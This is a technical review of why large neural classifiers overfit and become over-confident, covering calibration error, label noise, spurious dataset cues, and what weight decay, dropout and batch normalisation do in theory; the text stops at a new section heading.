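# Over-confidence and overfitting in large neural networks, and the limits of dropout, batch normalisation and weight decay under label noise and dataset bias

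## Background on large networks, label noise, dataset bias and regularisers

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label with a probability that the label is right. Two common failures are overfitting and over-confidence. A network overfits when it gets better on its training examples while getting worse on new ones. It is over-confident when the probabilities it reports are higher than its success rate, for instance when it reports 95% probability for a set of answers and only 80% of them are right. A familiar argument in machine learning is that both failures result from size. According to this argument, a network with more adjustable numbers than training examples can fit every label it receives, including the wrong ones, and can rely on misleading patterns in badly collected data, while reporting near-certainty. People who make this argument usually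 add that weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation, the standard techniques against overfitting, do not cure the problem.

### Classifiers, logits and loss

A classifier is a function from inputs to labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, illustrate this with mangoes. Each mango has a colour and a softness, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so it is a point in a square, and a classifier marks off the part of the square it labels good. Image classifiers work the same way, but with thousands of numbers per input instead of two. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

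A network computes its answer in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer before and passes it through a simple non-linear function; the results are the layer's activations. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fish become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the training label:

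$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This picture adds 0.41 to the sum if it is labelled "cat" and 2.41 if it is labelled "fish". Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, takes a small batch of examples at each step, calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the move.

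The loss can keep changing for a long time while the network's answers, and so its error rate, stay the same. Doubling all three logits, to 4, 2 and 0, leaves the answer as "cat" but raises its probability from 0.67 to 0.87. The loss falls to 0.14 if the label is "cat" and rises to 4.14 if it is "fish". Cross-entropy is sound in principle. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recalls the standard result that the expected cross-entropy is lowest exactly when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. But that result concerns the average over all possible data, and training has only a finite sample, which a large network can fit exactly.

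Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held back from training. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. Test error is a fair estimate of future performance only if the test examples come from the same source as the cases the network will be used on.

### More parameters than examples

An over-parameterised network has enough parameters to fit every training label, right or wrong. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, construct a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters that can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is 103,072 parameters. The small version of the Inception image network that they trained on CIFAR-10 had 1,649,402, or about 33 for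 every training image. The parameter count is only a rough guide to what a model can fit, because some models with very few parameters can also fit any labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the family of sine curves with one adjustable frequency, which can produce every two-way labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

Interpolation means fitting the training set with zero error. Memorisation means fitting an example by something particular to it rather than by a pattern that holds for new examples. A network could interpolate a clean, easy dataset with little memorisation, but if some labels are random, it must memorise those examples to interpolate, because no pattern predicts their labels.

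Statisticians long took interpolation as a sign of overfitting. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, argued that one should not expect a network with more weights than training examples to perform well on new data, and noted that this agreed with the folklore of the time. Yet modern networks often interpolate and still classify new examples well. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this benign interpolation, avoiding the more common name "benign overfitting" because it sounds like a contradiction. In a related finding called double descent, test error first falls as a model grows, then rises towards the size at which the model can just fit the training set, and falls again beyond it.

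A network that fits every training label does not necessarily overfit, but its training error is no longer a guide to its test error. If label noise means that even the best possible classifier would disagree with a share $q$ of the labels, then a network with zero training error must have a generalisation gap of at least $q$ on equally noisy test data, however many examples it has seen.

### Confidence and calibration

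The confidence of a prediction is the probability that the network gives to its own top answer. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In a perfectly calibrated network, 80 out of every 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 are right, and the same holds at every other level:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the network's answer, $Y$ is the true label and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence. Wang (2023) gives a medical example in the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning*. Among patients for whom a diagnostic system reports a 70% chance of a disease, about 70% should have it.

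Nobody can check the equation directly on a finite test set, where few predictions share exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin $B_m$, and weight the gaps by the number of predictions in the bin. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

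Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, which fall into three bins as follows.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.15 = 0.115, or 11.5 percentage points. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the network is over-confident. In the lowest bin the network is slightly under-confident, but the formula ignores the sign of the gap and adds it too. Establishing over-confidence therefore requires looking at the bins as well as the ECE. The ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall, because opposite errors within a bin cancel out. A low ECE does not make a classifier useful, since one that answered "heads, 50%" to every toss of a fair coin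 would have an ECE close to zero.

Temperature scaling can correct poor calibration with little computation. It divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax, with $T$ fitted on held-out data after training. A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence of every prediction. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order, so the predicted classes and the error rate stay the same.

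### Label noise

Label noise means wrong labels in the data, and its effects depend heavily on how the errors arise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey that cites error rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real-world datasets, describes noise by the probability that an example of true class $i$ is labelled $j$. In the simplest case, symmetric noise with $c$ classes and a noise rate $r$, a label stays right with probability $1 - r$ and changes to each of the wrong classes with probability $r/(c-1)$. For ten classes and a rate of 40%, these probabilities are 0.6 and about 0.044. Papers define the noise rate differently, so the same setting can mean different shares of wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues replace a chosen share of labels with a class drawn uniformly at random. With ten classes, one draw in ten gives the right class, so a setting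 of 40% yields only 36% wrong labels.

Under class-dependent noise, some confusions are more likely than others, but the probabilities are the same for every example in a class. An annotator is more likely to label a dog "cat" than "fish", whether the photograph is clear or blurry. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that symmetric and class-dependent models both ignore the properties of individual examples. Instance-dependent models let the probability of an error depend on the input itself. The standard example, also used in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026), is that a doctor is more likely to mislabel a blurry X-ray than a clear one.

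The type of label noise affects what a network can learn. Under 40% symmetric noise with ten classes, the correct label is still by far the most common one for any kind of image, so a network that learned only the general pattern would answer correctly. It could reproduce the errors only by memorising them individually. Instance-dependent errors, however, can form a pattern of their own. If annotators usually mistake small, distant huskies for wolves, "small, distant husky means wolf" becomes a regularity in the training data, and no technique that only discourages memorisation will remove it. Most experiments use symmetric or class-dependent noise, which is easy to produce, but real annotation errors are probably mostly closer to instance-dependent noise.

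### Dataset bias and spurious cues

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the collected data and the cases people will use the model on. It can mislead a model even when every label is correct. It is often a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

People mostly photograph cows on grass, for example, so grass predicts "cow" in almost any collection of pictures from the web. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), which introduced a test of animal recognition in unfamiliar places, includes a picture that a recognition system labelled "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with confidence 0.99. That output alone doesn't show how much of the confidence in "cow" came from the pasture.

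Suppose a classifier tells cows from camels using only the ground in each picture. Its test set holds 480 cows on grass, 480 camels on sand, 20 cows on sand and 20 camels on grass. Its average accuracy is 96%, even though it misclassifies every cow on sand and every camel on grass. To reveal such failures, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the data into groups, one for each combination of label and cue (here the ground), and measure performance on the group where the model does worst. The cow classifier's worst-group error is 100%. The main practical weakness of this measure is that somebody has to suspect the cue beforehand and record it for every test picture.

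Some authors use "bias" more broadly. Wang's survey, for example, includes the racial and gender skews of face datasets and the social inequalities behind them. Here, those count as dataset bias whenever they make the data differ from the cases the model will be used on.

### What weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation do

A regulariser is a change to training meant to improve results on new data, not on the training set. Weight decay, the oldest of the three considered here, shrinks every weight a little at each step:

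$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t)$$

The last term is the ordinary gradient step with learning rate $\eta$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$, the decay removes 1/100,000 of a weight at each step. Over 100,000 steps, a weight that received no gradient from the data would lose almost two thirds of its size, so weights stay large only if they keep lowering the loss.

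Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, credit weight decay to Hanson and Pratt (1988). For plain gradient descent, it is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$, to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that this equivalence fails for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so studies that report "weight decay" have not always tested the same regulariser.

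Wrong labels were part of the early case for weight decay. In a section of their 1991 paper titled "Learning with an unreliable teacher", Krogh and Hertz added random errors to the training targets of a linear network. The best decay strength was the variance of the errors divided by the average squared size of the true weights, and at that strength the decay "to some extent prevents the network from fitting the noise". The proof carries over to non-linear networks only for small errors and close to a solution, so it does not cover errors as large as labelling a picture of a cat "fish".

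Dropout sets a random share of a layer's units to zero at each training step. If $h_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, the next layer receives

$$\tilde{h}_i = m_i h_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1 - p \end{cases}$$

with a fresh draw of every $m_i$ each time. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, introduced it with $p = 0.5$ for hidden units. After training they kept all the units and halved their outgoing weights, since twice as many were now active. Their target was the overfitting of large networks on small training sets, which they put down to co-adaptation: a unit comes to be useful only in the company of several particular others, a combination tuned to the training examples. A unit that cannot count on its neighbours has to detect something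 useful by itself. Hinton and colleagues also describe dropout as a cheap way of averaging over an enormous number of networks that share their weights.

Batch normalisation has a different origin. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, wanted to speed up training, which they thought suffered because the inputs to each layer keep shifting as the layers below change. For each activation $x$ they compute the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ over the current batch, then rescale:

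$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad y = \gamma \hat{x} + \beta$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its weights. With batch normalisation, a higher learning rate and a few other changes, an Inception network reached 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, in 2.1 million training steps instead of 31 million.

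The regularising effect of batch normalisation is a by-product. The mean and variance depend on which other examples are in the batch, so the same image produces slightly different activations each time. This variation makes it harder to tune the network to one exact input. Ioffe and Szegedy found that they could remove dropout and cut the L2 penalty to a fifth. After training, fixed averages replace the batch statistics and the variation disappears. The method does not limit what the network can fit, because the layer can undo the normalisation entirely with suitable values of the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$.

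Batch normalisation also changes what weight decay does. Multiplying all the weights feeding a normalised layer by ten leaves the network's function unchanged, because the normalisation divides the ten out again. Shrinking those weights therefore cannot make the function simpler, but it enlarges the gradients and so alters how fast the layer changes during training. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) credits Van Laarhoven (2017) with showing that the original interpretation of weight decay, as a direct restraint on the network, does not hold for modern networks with normalisation layers. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) go further in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, concluding that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser and helps only by changing the course of training.

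Dropout, batch normalisation and weight decay treat a mislabelled image exactly like any other, since the label enters the training step only through the gradient of the loss. If they limit the fitting of wrong labels, they do so indirectly, because wrong labels are harder to fit. Their benefit is not guaranteed on ordinary data either. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026), in *Regularisation in neural networks*, tested nine techniques on ten datasets and found a significant gain from batch normalisation on three of them, from dropout on two and from an L2 penalty on one.

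### The argument as a chain of claims

Wang's survey states in a diagram caption that modern networks are often over-confident, that over-confidence accompanies overfitting, and that inadequate regularisation and data bias make overfitting worse, particularly in over-parameterised models. With label noise added, this argument contains five claims that can be true or false independently.

1. Large networks can fit wrong labels.
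2. Under ordinary training, they do fit them.
3. Fitting them makes the networks over-confident.
4. Dataset bias makes matters worse.
5. Weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation do not prevent this.

Wang's wording is more careful than the list. Wang writes "closely associated" rather than "causes", and "inadequate" regularisation leaves open the possibility that stronger regularisation would be enough. Guo and colleagues, whose experiments underlie much of this literature, likewise wrote that they "cannot claim causality" for the link between size, weak regularisation and poor calibration. Song and colleagues are firmer about remedies. They write that data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and batch normalisation "do not completely overcome the overfitting issue by themselves", though this still allows for a partial effect.

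The construction with $2n + d$ parameters proves that a network can fit any labelling, but not that gradient descent will find such a fit in practice. To test that, researchers have to train ordinary networks on data with known label errors, which they have usually introduced themselves. Audits of real datasets are then needed to establish how many wrong labels they contain, and of what kind. The number of passes over the data also matters. D'Angelo and colleagues contrast image classifiers, which are trained on each example many times, with large language models, which are trained on most of their text about once. A result from the first setting therefore need not hold in the second.

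Label noise by itself pushes a network towards under-confidence. Under 40% symmetric noise, the network with the lowest expected cross-entropy gives the right class a probability of 0.6. Scored against the true labels, that network would be almost always right and badly under-confident. Noise can produce over-confidence only if the network memorises the wrong labels instead of averaging over them, or if its confidence keeps growing after it has fitted the training set. Theory can predict when this growth should happen. A correlation between network size and ECE would not be enough to measure it, which requires experiments that change one factor at a time and record both calibration and error.

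Useful evidence about dataset bias comes from experiments that plant a spurious cue and report results for each group, from tests on data gathered elsewhere, and from audits that look for such cues in existing datasets. A test set from the same source as the training data doesn't help, because it contains the same cues.

Testing the claim about regularisers requires training runs with and without each one, and whether the claim is true may depend on what "prevent" means. D'Angelo and colleagues found that weight decay lowered test error but did not stop the network from reaching zero training error. The effect also depends on the regulariser's strength. Sagawa and colleagues could stop an image network from fitting its training set perfectly, but only with an L2 penalty 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one. A study that tests only default settings therefore can't support a claim about regularisers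 at all strengths.

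## Theory of over-confidence in networks that fit every label

### Fitting any labelling with 2n + d weights

The proof by Zhang and colleagues that $2n + d$ weights are enough to fit any labels is short. It uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of $d$ numbers each, the network is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot x - b_j,\, 0)$$

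The vector $a$ has $d$ entries, and there are $n$ thresholds $b_j$ and $n$ output weights $w_j$.

Almost any direction $a$ gives every training input a different value $s_i = a \cdot x_i$, provided no two inputs are identical. We fix such a direction, number the examples in order of $s_i$, and place one threshold just below each value, so that $b_1 < s_1 < b_2 < s_2 < \dots < b_n < s_n$. Example 1 then activates only unit 1, example 2 activates units 1 and 2, and so on. The output wanted for example 1 therefore determines $w_1$, the output wanted for example 2 then determines $w_2$, and this continues through $w_n$, because each new example activates one unit whose weight is not yet set.

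For three examples with $s$ = 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and target outputs +1, −1 and +1, the output weights are 2, −8 and 16. If the third label is an error and should have been −1, fitting it is no harder than fitting the correct label, which would only change $w_3$ from 16 to 12.

Zhang and colleagues extend the construction from one very wide layer to a network of depth $k$, with layers of width proportional to $n/k$ and a total number of weights still proportional to $n + d$. The inputs must be distinct, since no function can give two labels to the same image. The construction doesn't constrain the outputs between training points.

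The target outputs can be any real numbers. Multiplying all the $w_j$ by 1,000 turns outputs of +1 and −1 into +1,000 and −1,000, which fit the same labels with far higher confidence. Capacity alone therefore does not determine the network's confidence, which depends on training.

### Why training keeps enlarging the logits

With two classes, an example's margin, $m$, is the logit of its label minus the other logit. The network gives the label the probability $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, and the loss on the example is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. This loss falls towards zero as $m$ grows but never reaches it. Once every training margin is positive, doubling all of them lowers the loss on every example, so no finite weights minimise the training loss.

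Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this situation for a linear classifier. They assume linearly separable data, meaning that some weight vector gets every training example right. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \ln t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the decision boundary, with its length set so that those examples have margin 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The logarithm comes from the tail of the loss, where an example with a large margin $m$ contributes a gradient of about $e^{-m}$. The margin therefore grows at a rate proportional to $e^{-m}$, so it equals $\ln t$ plus a constant. Training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the margin of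 the nearest examples, while the training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes late training as mostly a continuing increase in the norm of the weights, with a slow rotation towards their final direction. If that direction misclassifies even one held-out example, the validation loss must eventually grow in proportion to $\ln t$.

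Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass over the training set), the norm of the last layer's weights doubled from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training error fell from 4% to zero. The validation error improved from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They argue that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse and advise against using it to decide when to stop training. That is right for someone who needs only the predicted class, but someone who relies on the probabilities has a worse model at epoch 4,000 unless they correct the probabilities after training.

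The theorem covers linear classifiers under gradient descent with a small fixed step. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended it to linear networks of any depth and showed that the direction can differ for losses with heavier tails than cross-entropy. For ReLU networks, Soudry and colleagues prove it only when a single layer is learning and the units have stopped switching on and off. In their test, training with Adam led to a different direction. The growth is more general than the direction, because any method that drives the training cross-entropy to zero must send every training margin to infinity. But the growth is logarithmic, so a real training run ends with moderately large logits, whose size depends on the length of the run.

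### A worked example

Suppose a two-class network gets every training example right with the same margin $m$. On test data it answers with the same confidence, but only 90% of its answers are right, so 90% of test examples have margin $m$ and 10% have margin $-m$. The test loss is

$$L(m) = 0.9 \ln(1 + e^{-m}) + 0.1 \ln(1 + e^{m})$$

This is lowest at $m = \ln 9$, about 2.2, where the confidence is 90%. The training loss is only $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, which keeps falling as $m$ increases further.

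Weight decay can stop the growth. In a linear classifier the margin is proportional to the length of the weight vector, so an L2 penalty amounts to adding $\frac{\lambda}{2} m^2$ to the training loss. The total is smallest when $\lambda m = 1/(1 + e^m)$. The last column of the table gives the $\lambda$ that puts the minimum at each margin.

| Margin $m$ | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test error | $\lambda$ |
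|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.413 | 10% | 0.27 |
| 2.2 | 90.0% | 0.105 | 0.325 | 10% | 0.046 |
| 3.4 | 96.6% | 0.034 | 0.370 | 10% | 0.010 |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.507 | 10% | 0.0013 |
| 10.0 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 1.000 | 10% | 0.000005 |

A penalty of 0.01 helps, but the network's confidence is still 96.6% when its accuracy is 90%. Only a penalty near 0.046 makes the network calibrated, and a stronger one makes it under-confident. The right penalty depends on test accuracy, and would be about 0.14 at 80% accuracy and about 0.002 at 99%. The training loss is the same function of $m$ in all of these cases, so it can't be used to choose the penalty, but held-out data can. For example, with $m = 5$ and a held-out accuracy of 90%, temperature scaling with $T$ of about 2.3 lowers the confidence to 90%.

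The calculation is the same whether the 10% are the network's own mistakes or wrong labels in the test set. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) study labels with a constant amount of noise, so no classifier could get them all right on new data. The training set is still separable, because the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. They prove that if gradient descent runs to convergence, the test loss grows without bound and the calibration error, here the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability, stays above a positive constant. If it stops at the right moment, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows.

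Their stopping rule compares the training loss with the loss of the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but gives no practical way to find it. It also assumes Gaussian inputs and labels that follow a logistic model. Wu and colleagues also connect early stopping to weight decay. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the weights lie within 45 degrees of the solution with an L2 penalty of $1/(\eta t)$, and the ratio of the two lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415. Training ten times longer is therefore roughly like using a penalty ten times weaker.

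In real training, a penalty can change a network's answers as well as its confidence, but in the example it changes only the confidence. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, separate the two effects by splitting the cross-entropy into calibration error, which an ideal adjustment of the probabilities after training would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. At $m = 5$ in the example, the test loss of 0.51 consists of 0.18 of calibration error and 0.33 of refinement error. Berta and colleagues prove, for a model of high-dimensional logistic regression, that the two errors are lowest at different penalty strengths. They therefore recommend choosing the model by its refinement error and correcting its calibration afterwards. They add that networks trained in a single pass over a large dataset are often well calibrated without correction. Such networks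 usually do not reach the stage this theory describes, in which all the training labels are fitted and the margins keep growing.

### The three regularisers in theory

With **weight decay**, the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights, but the network may still fit wrong labels. In the example, the best margin is positive for every $\lambda$, so the network still fits every training label, only with less confidence. In a real network, the penalty applies to all the weights together, so fitting wrong labels that need large weights may add more to the penalty than it removes from the rest of the loss. The theory above does not predict how strong weight decay must be for this to happen.

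**Dropout** also acts as a penalty on the weights, but one that depends on the data. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, analysed logistic regression in which each training step deletes every input feature with probability $\delta$ and divides the surviving ones by $1 - \delta$, which keeps the average input the same. The deletions make the model's score for each example vary at random. Because the loss curves upwards as a function of the score, this variation raises the average loss, by about half the curvature times the variance of the score. For weights $\beta_j$, inputs $x_{ij}$ and predicted probabilities $p_i$, the increase is approximately

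$$R(\beta) \approx \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \sum_{i} p_i (1 - p_i) \sum_{j} x_{ij}^2 \beta_j^2$$

This is an L2 penalty with a separate strength for each weight. The labels do not appear in it.

The factor $p_i(1 - p_i)$ matters more for over-confidence. It falls from 0.25 for a prediction of 50% to 0.09 for 90% and less than 0.007 for 99.3%, so the penalty favours confident predictions, as Wager and colleagues point out. In the worked example, the penalty would be proportional to $p(1-p)m^2$, which peaks at a margin of about 2.4 and then shrinks, so beyond that point it would encourage the margin to grow.

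The approximation is least reliable for very confident predictions, where Wager and colleagues found that it underestimates the true penalty. But dropout can also be analysed exactly, because training with it amounts to ordinary training on every thinned copy of every example, meaning every version that deleting features can produce. If some choice of weights classifies all these copies correctly, except those with no features left, which always score zero, the logits can again grow without limit. If every choice of weights misclassifies at least one of the remaining copies, the loss reaches its minimum at finite weights. Dropout therefore limits confidence when the correct answer depends on features that it sometimes deletes, but not when many redundant features point to the same answer.

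Wager and colleagues also show that dropout penalises rare but informative features only lightly, because a weight adds no penalty on examples where its feature is absent. They simulated data with 50 useful features, each present 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always present. On test examples containing a useful feature, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an ordinary L2 penalty. Dropout would presumably also penalise a rare spurious cue lightly if it predicted the training labels well. The formula applies only to generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, with dropout on the inputs. *Information Geometry of Dropout Training* (2022) argues that dropout in neural networks likewise acts as a penalty that depends on the Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to each weight.

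**Batch normalisation** cancels out the length of the weight vector $w$ that feeds a layer, so weight decay on those weights acts only through the learning rate, as van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, showed. If the weights become $\alpha$ times longer, the gradient becomes $\alpha$ times smaller, and a step of any given size also turns the longer vector $\alpha$ times less. The effective learning rate is therefore

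$$\eta_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\eta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

With batch normalisation, halving the length of the weights quadruples the effective learning rate. During training, the randomness of the gradients lengthens the weights and weight decay shortens them. In van Laarhoven's simplified model, these effects balance when the length is proportional to the fourth root of $\eta/\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The effective learning rate is then proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, so doubling the weight decay changes it as much as doubling the learning rate does.

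Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small batch-normalised network. Test error stayed roughly constant across combinations of $\eta$ and $\lambda$ with the same effective learning rate. When van Laarhoven rescaled the weights to length 1 after every step, changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference except at large values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that without weight decay, the growth of the weights cut the effective learning rate tenfold over the first 50 epochs. Reproducing the learning-rate schedule that weight decay creates gave nearly all of weight decay's benefit to test accuracy in these networks.

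Weight decay still has its usual effect at the end of the network. Van Laarhoven notes this for the scale parameters $\gamma$ of the last normalised layer, and it also holds for the weights that produce the logits, which usually have no normalisation after them. Decay there shrinks the logits and lowers confidence, much as in the worked example. Batch normalisation alone does not limit the logits, because these final weights can still grow. Soudry and colleagues even name batch normalisation as a condition under which their linear analysis roughly describes the last layer of a deep network, since it keeps that layer's inputs on a steady scale.

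### Over-confidence with fewer parameters than examples

The theory so far explains how a network that fits every label becomes over-confident. It does not follow that over-confidence requires such a network. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that plain logistic regression is over-confident even when it has the correct form and far more examples than parameters. With $d$ parameters and $n$ examples, whenever the model reports a probability $p$ above one half, the true probability is lower by about

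$$p - P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{f}(X) = p) \approx C_p \, \frac{d}{n}, \qquad C_p > 0$$

Here $\hat{f}(X)$ is the fitted model's predicted probability for input $X$. The fitted weight vector points in a slightly wrong direction and is too long for the information it carries, so the predicted logits are too large on average. Averaging the true probabilities over the remaining error lowers them further, because the logistic curve flattens as it approaches 1.

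The gap halves when $n$ doubles. In simulations with 100 parameters, Bai and colleagues found over-confidence at every ratio they tried, from 4 to 100 examples per parameter. They also ran logistic regression on 25,000 images from five classes of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers per image. It was over-confident both on the real labels and on artificial labels drawn from a logistic model.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, the labels follow the model, there is no regularisation, and $d$ and $n$ grow in a fixed proportion. If $d$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, classical statistics predicts that over-confidence and under-confidence are about equally likely. Bai and colleagues also constructed a replacement for the logistic curve that leads to under-confidence, although in their simulation this happened only for predictions between 50% and 51%. They expect an L2 penalty to reduce the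 over-confidence of logistic regression in general, and remark that the penalty strength that is best for accuracy may not be best for calibration.

Their result shows that models can be over-confident without being over-parameterised. It does not show whether extra parameters make over-confidence worse, because the number of parameters in their model equals the number of input dimensions, so the two cannot vary separately. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) separates them with a random features model, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random initial weights and only the second is trained. Adding hidden units then increases the number of trained parameters without changing the data.

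With almost no L2 penalty, this model was over-confident at every size. The calibration gap was largest around the size at which the model can just separate the training data, where the reported confidence carried no information about the true probability, and it shrank at larger sizes. The curve resembles double descent in test error. Contrary to the familiar argument, Clarté and colleagues conclude that over-parameterisation can improve calibration for a fixed number of examples.

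The penalty strength that minimised the test error removed the peak in the error curve, but the peak in the calibration curve remained and the model was still over-confident. The strength that minimised the test loss improved calibration at the expense of slightly more errors, and it made larger models under-confident. Applying temperature scaling to the model with the lowest test error largely resolved this trade-off, reducing the calibration gap to around 0.1 percentage points and removing its peak. The analysis assumes Gaussian inputs and noisy logistic labels, and the first layer is not trained. Clarté and colleagues acknowledge this last point as a limitation, since learned features account for much of the success of deep networks.

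### High confidence far from the training data

The results above concern test examples from the same source as the training data. On very different inputs, a ReLU network can be over-confident for a reason unrelated to overfitting. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that for almost any input $x$, a ReLU network's confidence on the scaled input $\alpha x$ approaches 100% as $\alpha$ grows.

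A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. An input moved outwards from the origin along a straight line eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Each logit then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others keeps growing, and the softmax probability of that logit's class approaches 1. The proof requires only that no two logits have exactly the same slopes in that region. It does not depend on the labels, so the same holds for a network trained on perfect labels.

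None of the three regularisers removes this property. Dropout is turned off after training, and batch normalisation with fixed averages is a linear step, so the finished network is still linear in each region. Weight decay can make the slopes gentler, as does dividing the logits by a temperature, but this only moves the high-confidence inputs further from the data. By contrast, Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored examples, give all classes nearly equal probability far from the data.

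The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, but pixel values have a fixed range. To test whether the effect matters in practice, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until networks trained with weight decay reported 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor needed was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they then cut the pixel values back to the valid range, the networks still reported more than 95% confidence on 98.7% to 99.9% of the images, depending on the dataset. They also trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the confidence. This reduced the share to 3.4% for CIFAR-10 with little change in test error, but only to 50.2% for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Even these networks reached 99.9% confidence when the images were scaled up enough, as the theorem implies.

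## Theory of when fitted label errors spoil other predictions

A network that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones. The damage depends on how widely each fitted error affects the network's predictions. An error may change the prediction for a single training image, or for every new image that resembles it.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

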